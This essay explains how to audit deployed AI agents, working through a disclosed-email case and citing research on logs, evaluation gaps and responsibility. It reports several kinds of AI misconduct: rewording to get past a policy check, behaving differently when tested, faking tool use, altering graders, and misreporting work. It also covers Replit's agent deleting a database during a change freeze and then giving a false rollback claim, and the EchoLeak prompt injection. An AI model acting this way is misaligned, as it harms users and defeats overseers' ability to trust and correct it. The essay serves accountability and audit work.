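# Establishing what a deployed AI agent did, whether it complied with policy, and who is responsible

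## Deployed AI agents and the three questions after they act

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools over several steps, with little or no human direction at each one. A chatbot can write a refund letter, but a person has to send it, whereas an agent can look up the customer, write and send the letter, and pay the refund. After an agent does something that affects other people, somebody may need to find out what it did, whether it was allowed to do it, and who is responsible for the result.

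The word "agent" has no agreed definition, according to IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Singapore government's guidance for companies that deploy agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 agents, used four requirements to decide which products to include. The product must do most of a task without continuous input from the user, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, and cope with vague instructions across different tasks. It must also have write access to a computer, so that it can change things as well as produce text. Write access matters most here, because without it there would be little to investigate.

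Besides the model, IMDA lists instructions, memory and tools among the core components of such a product. A revision in May 2026 added controls (access limits, automatic guardrails, human approvals) and logging to the list.

### How a tool call becomes a side effect

A language model produces text, and other software must carry out any action, such as sending an email. The model requests an action through a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as an address, a subject line and a message. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, documentation for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the usual loop. The application sends the model the user's message and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with one or more tool calls and stops. The application runs each call and sends back the results with the conversation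 so far, and the model continues. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for another reason, such as a length limit.

A side effect is a change the agent makes outside itself, such as sending an email, making a payment or deleting a file. It occurs when the application executes the tool call, which is a separate event from the model's request. If a check refuses the request, there is a tool call but no side effect. A transcript (the step-by-step text of a run) that contains a request to send an email therefore does not prove that the email was sent. The model's closing message that "the email has been sent" is only as reliable as the result the application returned, because the model receives that result and a description of the tool, but never the code that did the work.

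Where the code runs also affects who can keep evidence. Most tools run on systems the application's builder controls. For web search and a few others, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers, and the builder receives a list of what ran and what came back.

Many tools connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that 20 of the 30 agents in the index supported at the end of 2025. A tool's maker can attach four hints about its side effects: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive or only additive, whether repeating the same call is safe, and whether it deals with outside parties (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An email tool writes, reaches outside parties, and sends a second copy if the call is repeated. The protocol does not define it as destructive, because it only adds a message. IMDA, however, groups sending communications with deleting data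 and making payments as irreversible actions, and suggests human approval before any of them. A builder who required confirmation only for tools marked destructive would let the agent send the email without it.

The hints can also be false. A tool marked read-only may still delete files, so the protocol requires applications to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted source.

### One email and the parties around it

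*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses one ordinary case throughout. A company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service and drafts an email for an employee. It tries to send the email, but a policy check blocks it. The agent changes the text and tries again. This time a human approves, and the email goes out. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed private data.

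At least six kinds of party have some connection with that email:

- The model developer trained the language model. Nearly all the agents in the index relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so this is usually OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.
- The agent builder added the instructions, tools and controls that turned the model into a product. IMDA divides this work between platform providers and the makers of particular applications.
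- The deployer is the company that put the agent to work under its own authority.
- The user is the employee who gave the agent its task.
- Tool makers supplied the connections to the customer database, the outside service and the mail system.
- Outsiders are the recipient and the customers whose data the email contained. None of them agreed to deal with an agent.

One organisation can fill several of these roles, as when a company builds the agent it deploys. The principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, may be the company or the employee, depending on whose authority the agent was using. The human who approved the email could be that employee, or a colleague who had seen nothing of the task before being asked to approve it.

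Staufer and colleagues describe an agent that a business builds on a vendor's platform as a joint product in which neither company fully controls or sees the other's contribution. The vendor cannot anticipate every use, and the business cannot inspect the behaviour of the underlying model. Outsiders see even less. For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI. Vendors of enterprise platforms generally leave that duty to the business customer, so the recipient of the email may well have thought a person wrote it.

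IMDA holds that deployers remain accountable for what their agents do, and advises them to divide obligations with their suppliers by contract. The recipient can therefore at least complain to the deployer. This leaves open what the suppliers owe to the recipient or to the customers, who signed none of those contracts.

### What happened, whether it complied, and who was responsible

Nian and colleagues ask what happened in the email case, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. "Policy" here means any rule that someone can check an action against, whether a law, a provider's usage rules, a deployer's instructions or a user's limits. Testing before release cannot answer these three questions because they concern one particular run.

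What a deployed AI agent did, whether it complied with policy, and who is responsible are separate questions. Answering one can leave the others open, so even a good log may not settle all three.

A finding of compliance means little until someone states the rule, even when nobody disputes what happened. Suppose the company's log holds both drafts, the refusal, and the approver's name with the time of approval. If the rule was "do not reveal who the customer is" and the email gave a job title and a small town, people can still disagree about whether the agent complied. If the rule was that every outgoing email needs prior approval, the same run clearly complied.

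A much poorer log might show only that a named manager approved the email and that it was sent a minute later. That would be enough to determine whether the approval rule was followed, but not to recover the text or learn that a check had blocked an earlier version. A sparse log can also establish a violation without showing its cause. The private data may have entered the email through the employee's instructions, the model's choice of what to include, or a tool that returned more of the customer's record than the agent requested.

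The question of responsibility can be settled first, in at least one sense of the word. Before anyone has opened the log, a company may tell the recipient that it is responsible for whatever its agent sends. It still does not know what the agent did or which rule, if any, the agent broke.

The separation has a limit, because checking compliance with a rule requires the facts that the rule mentions, though not a full account of what happened. For example, checking an approval rule requires some evidence of approvals.

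### Accountability, auditability, auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing, terms that people often use loosely. Accountability is the goal, and it is achieved when an auditor can establish whether a run complied with policy and, if not, who or what was responsible. Auditability is a system's capacity to produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is the process of using the available evidence to reconstruct behaviour, check it against policy and assign responsibility. Even excellent auditors may be unable to audit an agent if its software never recorded approvals.

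The paper's main thesis is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is nearly true by definition, since the paper defines accountability as being able to reach findings from a record. Elsewhere, accountability means more than this. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations, which identified 113 distinct conceptions of it. Across disciplines, Cranefield and Oren find a common core in which one party gives an account of its conduct to another that has the standing to demand it. The two parties debate the account, and the one that demanded it passes judgment and may impose a penalty or require a remedy.

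Good records help the company give its account and provide evidence for the debate that follows. They do not oblige the company to reply to the recipient of the email, or give the recipient the power to demand a remedy. Auditability therefore looks necessary for well-founded findings, but someone must also be obliged to answer for them.

### The five-part verdict

A defensible audit, for Nian and colleagues, ends in a verdict with five parts, which they write as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Applied to the email, the parts are these:

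| Part | Meaning | In the email case |
|---|---|---|
| s | The action under audit | Sending the second version, with its address and text |
| c | The context in which the action occurred | The blocked first attempt, the changed wording, the approval |
| ν | "Comply" or "violate", under a stated policy | For example, "violate", under a rule against disclosing customer data |
| r | The responsible component or chain | The employee, the agent, the email tool and the mail service, with the approver's step among them |
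| σ | The guarantee that protects the record | Whether anyone could have altered the log unnoticed |

Without the context, an auditor who sees a database query followed by an email cannot tell a clean run from a retry that bypassed the check after a refusal. The approval does not settle this, because the approver may not have known about the refusal. The other four parts of the formula rely on σ. If an employee could have edited the log overnight, the findings depend on that employee's honesty.

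Nian and colleagues argue that all five parts are necessary because the evidence for any one can fail while the evidence for the others holds, and they pair each part with metrics. They acknowledge that the argument is informal, and they have not yet reached a complete verdict on a deployed system. The formula also omits the case where the record lacks a fact that the rule requires. The policy is then undecidable from the record, and the auditor cannot assign either value of ν.

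### Four senses of "responsible"

The r in the verdict stands for a "responsible component or responsibility chain". Holding a component responsible sounds odd because the word "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated them in 1968 with a story about a sea captain, which Johnson reproduces in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, got drunk every night, and was responsible for the loss of the ship. He maintained that the winter storms were responsible, but the courts found him legally responsible.

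Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adapt Hart's distinctions to AI systems and arrive at four senses:

- Causal: the actor was a cause of the outcome, though perhaps neither the only cause nor the most important one.
- Role-based: the actor has the tasks and duties that come with its position.
- Moral: the outcome is attributable to the actor as its author, or others may justly blame the actor for it.
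- Legal: the law can make the actor pay compensation, punish it or place it under an order.

Causal responsibility is the easiest kind to acquire. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, in which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The employee's request, the model's wording and the manager's approval all plausibly pass, since the email depended on each of them. Passing the test does not imply fault. In Johnson's example, a driver who has a heart attack and runs a stop sign causes an accident but does not deserve blame for it.

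An AI agent can be responsible in the sense of causing an outcome, and it can have a role only in the sense that it has tasks. Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot have duties, be morally responsible or be legally liable. No legal system treats AI systems as persons, and the researchers hold that these systems are not moral agents because they cannot choose to act differently. Philosophers also give other reasons, such as a lack of consciousness or understanding. An incident report that concludes "the agent was responsible" therefore identifies a cause but not anyone who must answer to the recipient.

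A party may also be legally responsible without being causally responsible, though the literature is not unanimous on this. Porter and colleagues treat causation as a necessary condition of both legal liability and moral responsibility. *What's my role?* (2024), which builds on their work for safety-critical systems, allows for vicarious responsibility, in which one party is responsible for another's actions without having contributed to them causally. If that is right, a company that shows it did nothing to cause the disclosure may still be legally liable for it.

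## Why alignment and testing before release do not answer these questions

Alignment is the work of making a model behave as its developer and users intend, mostly through training. Pre-deployment evaluation is testing before release to estimate what a model or agent can do and how often it misbehaves. Nian and colleagues accept that this work makes harmful actions less likely. But they argue that when an agent sends a bad email, even a company that has done both well must still reconstruct what the agent did, check it against policy and establish who is responsible.

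The argument runs as follows:

1. Alignment changes how likely a kind of behaviour is, and evaluation estimates how likely it is.
2. A side effect is a particular event, such as one email to one recipient.
3. That event also depended on things absent from the test, such as live tools and the data in them, software updates, a human's approval, or the actions of other agents.
4. So no rate from training or testing settles what happened in the particular case.

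Even if the test had reproduced real use exactly, it would have given only a rate, which does not establish what the agent did in a particular case. Because the test differed from real use, the rate may also be wrong.

### From a rate to a particular event

Suppose an agent obeys its rules in 99.99% of its actions and takes a million actions a day. About 100 actions a day then break a rule, and nobody can tell from the rate which ones. That 100 is also only an average. If violations were independent, the daily count would usually fall between 80 and 120, but one faulty update could cause 3,000 in an afternoon and add less than a tenth to the year's total.

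The compliance rate is still evidence. Suppose recipients complain about half of all violations and about one in a thousand compliant actions. The company then receives roughly 1,050 complaints a day, of which 50 are justified, so any one complaint has about a 5% chance of being right. Taking most complaints at face value would ignore how rare violations are, an error that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes as the base rate fallacy. But a company that dismissed every complaint because its agent is 99.99% compliant would reject 50 justified complaints a day. To tell these from the other 1,000, it needs evidence about each run.

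Lawyers and philosophers have long argued about whether statistics alone can justify a verdict. Suppose the agents of two companies write to the same customer, one of them reveals her address to a stranger, and nobody knows which. If one company's agent sent 75% of the emails, that company is probably responsible, yet many people would hesitate to hold it liable on that basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such cases as a key challenge to the view that courts should reason by probabilities. *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence* (Ross 2021) defends some use of bare statistics against arguments that apply the norms for individual inquirers to courts. The dispute matters less for agents than for many older cases, because a company can usually record which agent sent each email. A company that chose not to keep such records is in a poor position to rely on the statistics.

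Statisticians similarly distinguish between claims about groups and claims about individuals. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) illustrates the distinction with a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then that it had caused theirs. The court would consider the general claim only for the 80 mg dose, and it found the individual claim unproved in both of the cases selected for closer attention. According to *The Probability of Causation* (2017), expert testimony about groups is "at best indirect" in its relevance to an individual case.

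A pre-release test is evidence about a group of runs. It helps with what Dawid and Musio call forecasting (is this agent likely to disclose private data?) and decision (should the company let it send email unsupervised?). It helps much less with attribution. Suppose the agent reworded its email after a refusal, and the email disclosed private data. Did the rewording cause the disclosure? Dawid and Musio point out that a question of this form involves no unknown events. We know that both events happened but not whether one caused the other, so even a complete log may leave attribution open.

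### How far behaviour in tests differs from behaviour in use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between test results before release and performance in the real world. The most detailed measurement of that gap is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers graded real traffic in the same way and compared the rates of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

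They compared this method with one of OpenAI's standard tests, which consists of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For misbehaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. The standard test did so 54% of the time, which is close to chance. The comparison covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material, because the standard test has no prompts for misaligned actions like deceiving the user about tool use.

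For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay where it had been with the previous model. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues also found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was deployed than from one model to the next, although changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this.

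One reason for the gap is that models can recognise tests. Asked whether transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9% to 100% of test transcripts as evaluations, against 5.4% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but in alignment tests GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, against 0.018% of real conversations, and the graders more often judged that this had affected its decisions.

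The forecasts were all for ChatGPT conversations, and agents are harder to simulate. One run may involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and outside services. Recreating the state of all these systems on a given day is often infeasible, and running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues tried having a second model imitate the tools, on roughly 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI staff. When the second model had access to the original run, the code as it was at the time, past tool results and read-only network services, a model asked to pick the real run chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time. Without those aids, the figure was 11.6%. Few outside testers could assemble such material for a company's customer database and mail system.

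Tests can also make an agent look worse than it is. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites work on Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to near zero. Because the error can go in either direction, nobody can correct for it by assuming that real behaviour is somewhat worse. One remedy is to compare tests with records of real use, as *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) does with logs of a coding agent at the UK's AI Security Institute. The comparison separates suspicion caused by an artificial environment from suspicion caused by the task itself, which would presumably arise in real use too.

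### Better alignment, blocking and dashboards

Better alignment would make justified complaints rarer. If the agent in the example broke a rule once a day instead of a hundred times, nearly all of the thousand or so daily complaints would be unfounded, but the company would still need records to show that. Nian and colleagues add that many failures come from tools that change, outside services, human approvals and combinations of agents, none of which the model's training controls. A perfectly aligned model could still disclose private data if a database tool returned the wrong customer's record. They also cite work on why training models to refuse harmful requests carries over poorly to agents. An agent's action is often harmful because it uses authority the user did not grant, and the text the model receives may give no sign of this.

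OpenAI monitors what its models do as well as aligning them. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls alignment the "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still added monitoring to all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, which takes significant computing power.

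Blocking a bad action before it happens is better, where it works, than explaining it well afterwards, so someone might still prefer to spend the money on blocking. In the email case, however, blocking stopped only the first draft. Nian and colleagues also argue that a blocked action still needs an explanation, an allowed action needs a trace, and a human override needs a record of where it came from.

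The blocking tool Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless tool calls. The perfect score is still only a test result on known attacks, and at a million harmless tool calls a day, a 1.2% error rate would produce about 12,000 false alarms. People whose legitimate payments the tool had blocked would also have questions. A company rarely has to choose between blocking and auditing, because the checkpoint that can stop a tool call can also record it with little delay.

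Many companies already have monitoring dashboards that show prompts, tool calls, errors and costs. Such monitoring looks closer to auditing than alignment or testing does, but it is usually used to answer questions about the system as a whole. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, sorts monitoring into six categories by what it measures: function, infrastructure, interaction with humans, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects. A system can do well in all six and still make a serious mistake in one email. According to the report, developers, hosts and providers also each have only part of the information. A participant at one of the workshops behind the report asked whether there was "some way to backtrack" after a harm.

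Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that a company can learn a lot from monitoring and still be unable to reconstruct a single run. The researchers analysed nearly a million tool calls that customers' software had requested from Claude. They could not reliably link separate requests into one session, and when Claude ordered a financial trade, they could not tell whether anyone had executed it or it was part of a simulation.

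Nian and colleagues argue that a dashboard can record prompts and tool names but omit approvals, categories of data, and the caller's identity, and lack any protection against tampering. Their objection is to what most dashboards contain, so a company that added those fields and protected them would already have much of an audit record. It would also want the dashboard's alerts to help it choose which actions to review, since it cannot audit a million a day by hand.

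### Harm that nobody can undo

An audit comes too late to undo some harm, such as the recipient of the email learning what it contained. Nian and colleagues answer objections about alignment, blocking, dashboards and cost, but not this one, which is harder to answer than the others.

It might not apply very often. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes a million actions a day would take 8,000 irreversible ones. If violations fell evenly across actions, fewer than one of the day's hundred violations would be irreversible on average. In the same sample, about 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way.

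There is no reason to expect violations to be spread so evenly, though, and the 0.8% figure is uncertain. Claude classified the calls, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit files repeatedly. The share of irreversible actions would be far higher for an agent that writes to customers or moves money all day.

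After irreversible harm, an audit can still help the company warn the customers whose data leaked, compensate them, and keep the agent from repeating the mistake. A manager who knows that the log will show who approved an email may also read the email more carefully. But if a harm is too large for anyone to compensate the victims or prevent a repeat, only preventing it in the first place helps, and testing is weak here as well. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is about 10%).

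The remaining option is to limit what the agent can do, through narrow permissions and human approval before irreversible actions. A company that cannot afford both these limits and better logs should probably pay for the limits first.

The table sets the five practices side by side, using the email case.

| Practice | When it happens | What it provides | What it leaves open about the email |
|---|---|---|---|
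| Alignment | Mostly before release | A lower chance that the model discloses private data | Whether this email disclosed any |
| Evaluation | Mostly before release | An estimate of how often the agent discloses private data | Whether this run was one of the failures |
| Run-time blocking | Just before a tool call executes | A decision to stop or allow this action | Whether the decision was right |
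| Monitoring | During use, usually across many runs | Trends, and alerts about unusual runs | Who approved the text and what they knew, unless the system recorded it |
| Audit | After the action | Findings about this run, as far as the evidence allows | How to undo the disclosure |

An audit depends on the other practices more than the table shows. Nian and colleagues point out that before deployment people can inspect code but not behaviour, and afterwards they have only the evidence that survives. Someone therefore has to check before release that the email tool records approvals.

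### Where testing and auditing meet

Testers have begun to need the same kind of evidence as auditors. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a pass-or-fail score is not enough to judge an agent. Agents have passed tests by finding the answers online or altering the grading code. An agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same score as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of a company's code. The paper proposes log analysis, the systematic study of a test run's inputs, the agent's actions at each step, and the outputs.

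The researchers tried this on τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent serves simulated airline customers, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and must follow a written policy. They looked at 13 models. The usual score, pass^5, estimates how often an agent would succeed at a task in all of five independent attempts:

pass^5 = the average over all tasks of C(c, 5) / C(n, 5)

Here n is the number of attempts at a task, c is the number of successes, and C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five of the n attempts. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task scores only about 59%.

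Using the logs, the researchers found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Eight had faults in the database or the grading, and eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions. In the other nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy the agent was told to follow, so an agent could fail the test by complying. Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that the models scored under 2% on those tasks. Some rise was to be expected because the search began with tasks that almost every agent failed, but the researchers also checked each task by hand.

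The logs revealed a weakness that was not visible in the scores. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy, and Kirgis and colleagues counted how often the agent gave in by granting an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

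Log analysis at this scale relies on language models as judges, and testing those judges may raise the same problems as testing the agents. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than acting well over thousands of steps, and they want humans to check a sample of the judges' labels. This is reasonable for estimating a rate, where a few wrong labels change little. But in an audit of one email, a single wrong label could be the entire finding, so an auditor needs to read the transcript itself.

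Test results can also bear on negligence after an incident. If a developer's own tests had shown that customers could talk its agent into improper refunds, the developer could hardly claim that such a refund was unforeseeable.

Findings from incidents can improve training and tests, as Rao and colleagues recommend. After calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1, OpenAI tracked it in later models. If an audit of the email case showed that the agent had reworded its message to get past a refusal, testers could add runs in which a check refuses the first attempt to see what the agent does next.

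## Reconstructing what the agent did

When the recipient of the email complains, the company's auditor has to work from whatever the software stored during the run. Running the agent again will not show what happened, because the same task can lead to different tool calls in a different order each time (*AgentTrails*, 2026).

### What a usable record contains

The record of each tool call needs to include the arguments the model supplied and the result the tool returned. If the record shows only that the agent queried the customer database at 10:14, an investigator can't tell from it whose file the agent read or whether the tool returned more than the agent had requested.

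The auditor also needs the input the model received at each step, which may differ from the data the application had. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so applications often shorten long tool results and replace older parts of a conversation with summaries. Suppose the customer's file ended with a note not to mention her address in emails, and the application cut the file off after the first page. The database log would show that the agent had fetched the note, and an auditor who read only that log would blame the model for ignoring an instruction it never received.

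Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend recording the exact version of the model and of the software around it. Small changes to either can greatly affect behavior. In May 2025, a change to the standing instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, made it bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A month earlier, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o had made the model flatter its users. OpenAI suspected the cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. A log containing only the name "GPT-4o" would not show whether the updated model wrote an email sent that week.

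The record should also include retries, refusals, approvals, handoffs between agents, and the permissions the agent held at the time. Companies seem to want such records. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance, and 76.1% rated transparent audit trails critical or highly critical. Both authors work for Credo AI, which sells governance software.

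Logs usually list events in order but, according to *AgentTrails*, rarely show which step used which earlier result. If two database queries came before the draft, the order alone does not show which of them supplied the private detail, although an auditor with the full results could compare them with the email. Logs may also show that an action was allowed without showing whether it happened. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a system that stores each decision to allow or refuse a tool call before it answers the agent. Under deliberately induced faults, 287 of 155,946 requests left a stored decision but received no answer, and 4,548 decisions arrived after the agent's software had stopped waiting. A record that the email was allowed therefore does not prove that it was sent, and the auditor needs the mail service's confirmation to establish that.

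### Measuring the gaps

Nian and colleagues define four metrics for how much of a run survives in the record. To see how they work, suppose the email run consisted of ten actions in six phases:

| Phase | Actions | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | Two database queries and a request to an outside service | All three, but the queries lack their arguments and results |
| Drafting | Opening a template, saving a draft | Both |
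| First attempt | Trying to send the email, which the policy check refuses | Nothing |
| Revision | Reopening the draft, saving a changed version | Both, but they look like ordinary drafting |
| Approval | A manager's approval | The approval |
| Sending | Sending the email | The sent email |

Each action has five required fields: its type, its arguments, its result, the time, and who or what carried it out.

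The action coverage rate is the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record at all:

action coverage = 9 / 10 = 0.90

Record fidelity is the average share of required fields that survive, counting only the recorded actions. Seven of the nine have all five fields, and the two queries have three each:

record fidelity = (7 × 5/5 + 2 × 3/5) / 9 = 8.2 / 9 ≈ 0.91

Lifecycle phase coverage is the share of phases that an auditor can recognise from the record, which means inferring both that the phase occurred and what kind of phase it was. The revision does not count, because without the refusal its two entries look like more drafting:

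phase coverage = 4 / 6 ≈ 0.67

Gap burden is the total size of the phases that the auditor cannot recognise, either in steps or in time. Here it is one step for the first attempt and two for the revision:

gap burden = 1 + 2 = 3 steps

These numbers mean little on their own. A log that recorded only tool names could have perfect coverage and almost no fidelity. Deleting the two poor database entries would lower coverage to 0.70 but raise fidelity from 0.91 to 1.00, because fidelity excludes unrecorded actions. Phase coverage could be 0.9 whether the missing phase had one step or a thousand, which is why Nian and colleagues add gap burden.

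All four metrics also weight every action and field equally. The log in the example scores about 90% on coverage and fidelity but lacks the refusal and the query results, which are probably what the auditor most needs. If it had lost the opening of the template instead, coverage would still be 0.90, but the loss would be harmless. Nian and colleagues let each company set its own passing scores and give no guidance on the values. A company would probably do better to list the entries its logs must contain than to aim for 95%.

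An auditor who has only the log cannot calculate coverage, because the log shows nine actions and the auditor does not know there were ten. The metrics are therefore most useful in trials where someone keeps an independent list. Shaw, for example, compared the stored decisions with the client's own list of requests. After a real incident, a phase missing from the log may never have happened or may have gone unrecorded. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase could distinguish these cases, but they regard the problem as open.

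### How a missing refusal changes the story

Someone reading the log in the example would see that the agent wrote a draft, revised it, got approval and sent the email. The revision looks like diligence, but the agent made it because a check had blocked the first version.

The auditor needs the refused draft, the reason for the refusal and the message the agent received about it, because an entry recording only that the check blocked something would not show whether the agent evaded the rule. If the first draft contained a customer's address and the second contained the same address spelled differently, the agent got around the rule. If the check refused an oversized attachment, the agent was right to remove it, and the disclosure has some other explanation. To judge the approval, the auditor also needs a record of what the manager had on screen.

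### Sorting the possible causes

Once the auditor knows the sequence of events, the next step is to work out what could have produced it. Ezell and colleagues adapt methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

- System factors come from how people built the agent: its training data and feedback, the learning methods, the standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools. The instructions for the email agent might never have mentioned customers' privacy.
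- Contextual factors are conditions of the particular run, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or misleading information. The database tool might have returned a customer's whole file when the agent needed one line.
- Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry the action out. The agent might have treated the refusal as an objection to its wording. Ezell and colleagues use the term for observable behaviour and do not assume that agents think as people do.

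One incident can involve all three groups, which overlap somewhat. The framework is useful mainly because it suggests hypotheses and shows what evidence would test them. Ezell and colleagues apply it to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public information showed that Copilot's filters had stopped neither the malicious email nor the outgoing data. It did not show whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's request or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These two faults may need different repairs. Distinguishing them would require the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, and the model's responses and written reasoning.

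What a company should keep is more than it should publish. Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to retain:

- the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and identifiers
- logs of changes to the model and the surrounding software
- the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart

By default, an incident report would contain only redacted logs, the exact versions, the non-sensitive settings and a description of the tools. Investigators could request the rest, and after a severe incident they could get secure access to the system itself. Where no law requires companies to provide this information or access, investigators depend on the companies' goodwill.

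Reconstruction also depends on how long the provider keeps its records. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers arrange for no storage. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that companies extend when an incident needs investigating, but this works only if someone complains before the default period ends. If the recipient of the email noticed the disclosure after six weeks, a provider with a 30-day limit would have deleted its copy, and the deployer's own log might be the only record left.

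### The agent's own account

The quickest way to find out what an agent did is to ask it. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, tried this in July 2025 after Replit's coding agent deleted his live database during a freeze on changes. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent replied that it had run unauthorised commands, panicked when its queries came back empty, and violated an instruction to wait for human approval. It also told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data.

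Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the agent's statement that it had deleted data from the production database. Its statement about the rollback was false. Lemkin soon posted that the rollback had worked after all, in a message that LatestLY reproduced, although Fortune reported that he recovered the data manually. The Stack quoted a description of the feature in which a rollback includes database changes. A log could show an empty result followed by a destructive command, but not that the agent ran the command because it panicked.

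If Lemkin had believed the agent about the rollback, he might have given up on data he could still recover. Replit evidently also wanted more than the agent's confession, since NDTV reported that Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened".

Agents' reports leave out far more than they get wrong. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares reports with logs for 5,115 sessions and finds that the average report mentioned 9.4% of the actions the agent took. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. A summary has to omit most of the log, but a detail like a refused first attempt could be lost with the rest.

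It is unclear how often an agent's ordinary report of its work is false. Two papers give figures, but only as shares of known failures. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, agents misstated what they had done in 679 cases (10.3%). One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged but reported changing it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misaligned episodes.

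Some of these reports would be hard to recognize as false from their text alone. In some examples from *MCAIR* (2026), an agent that cannot open a required file uses another source or guesses an answer without disclosing it, then reports success. An auditor should therefore treat the report as a list of claims to check. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites advice to link such reports to command traces, differences between file versions, and checks of the resulting state. For the email, the auditor can check the report against the mail server's copy. The auditor should still keep the report, because it may explain why the employee saw no reason to look further.

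### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Some governance professionals whom Elsayed and Jones interviewed regard these traces as a "gold-mine" for debugging because they show how the agent reached a decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody should rely on a chain of thought to show how an agent reached a decision without further checks.

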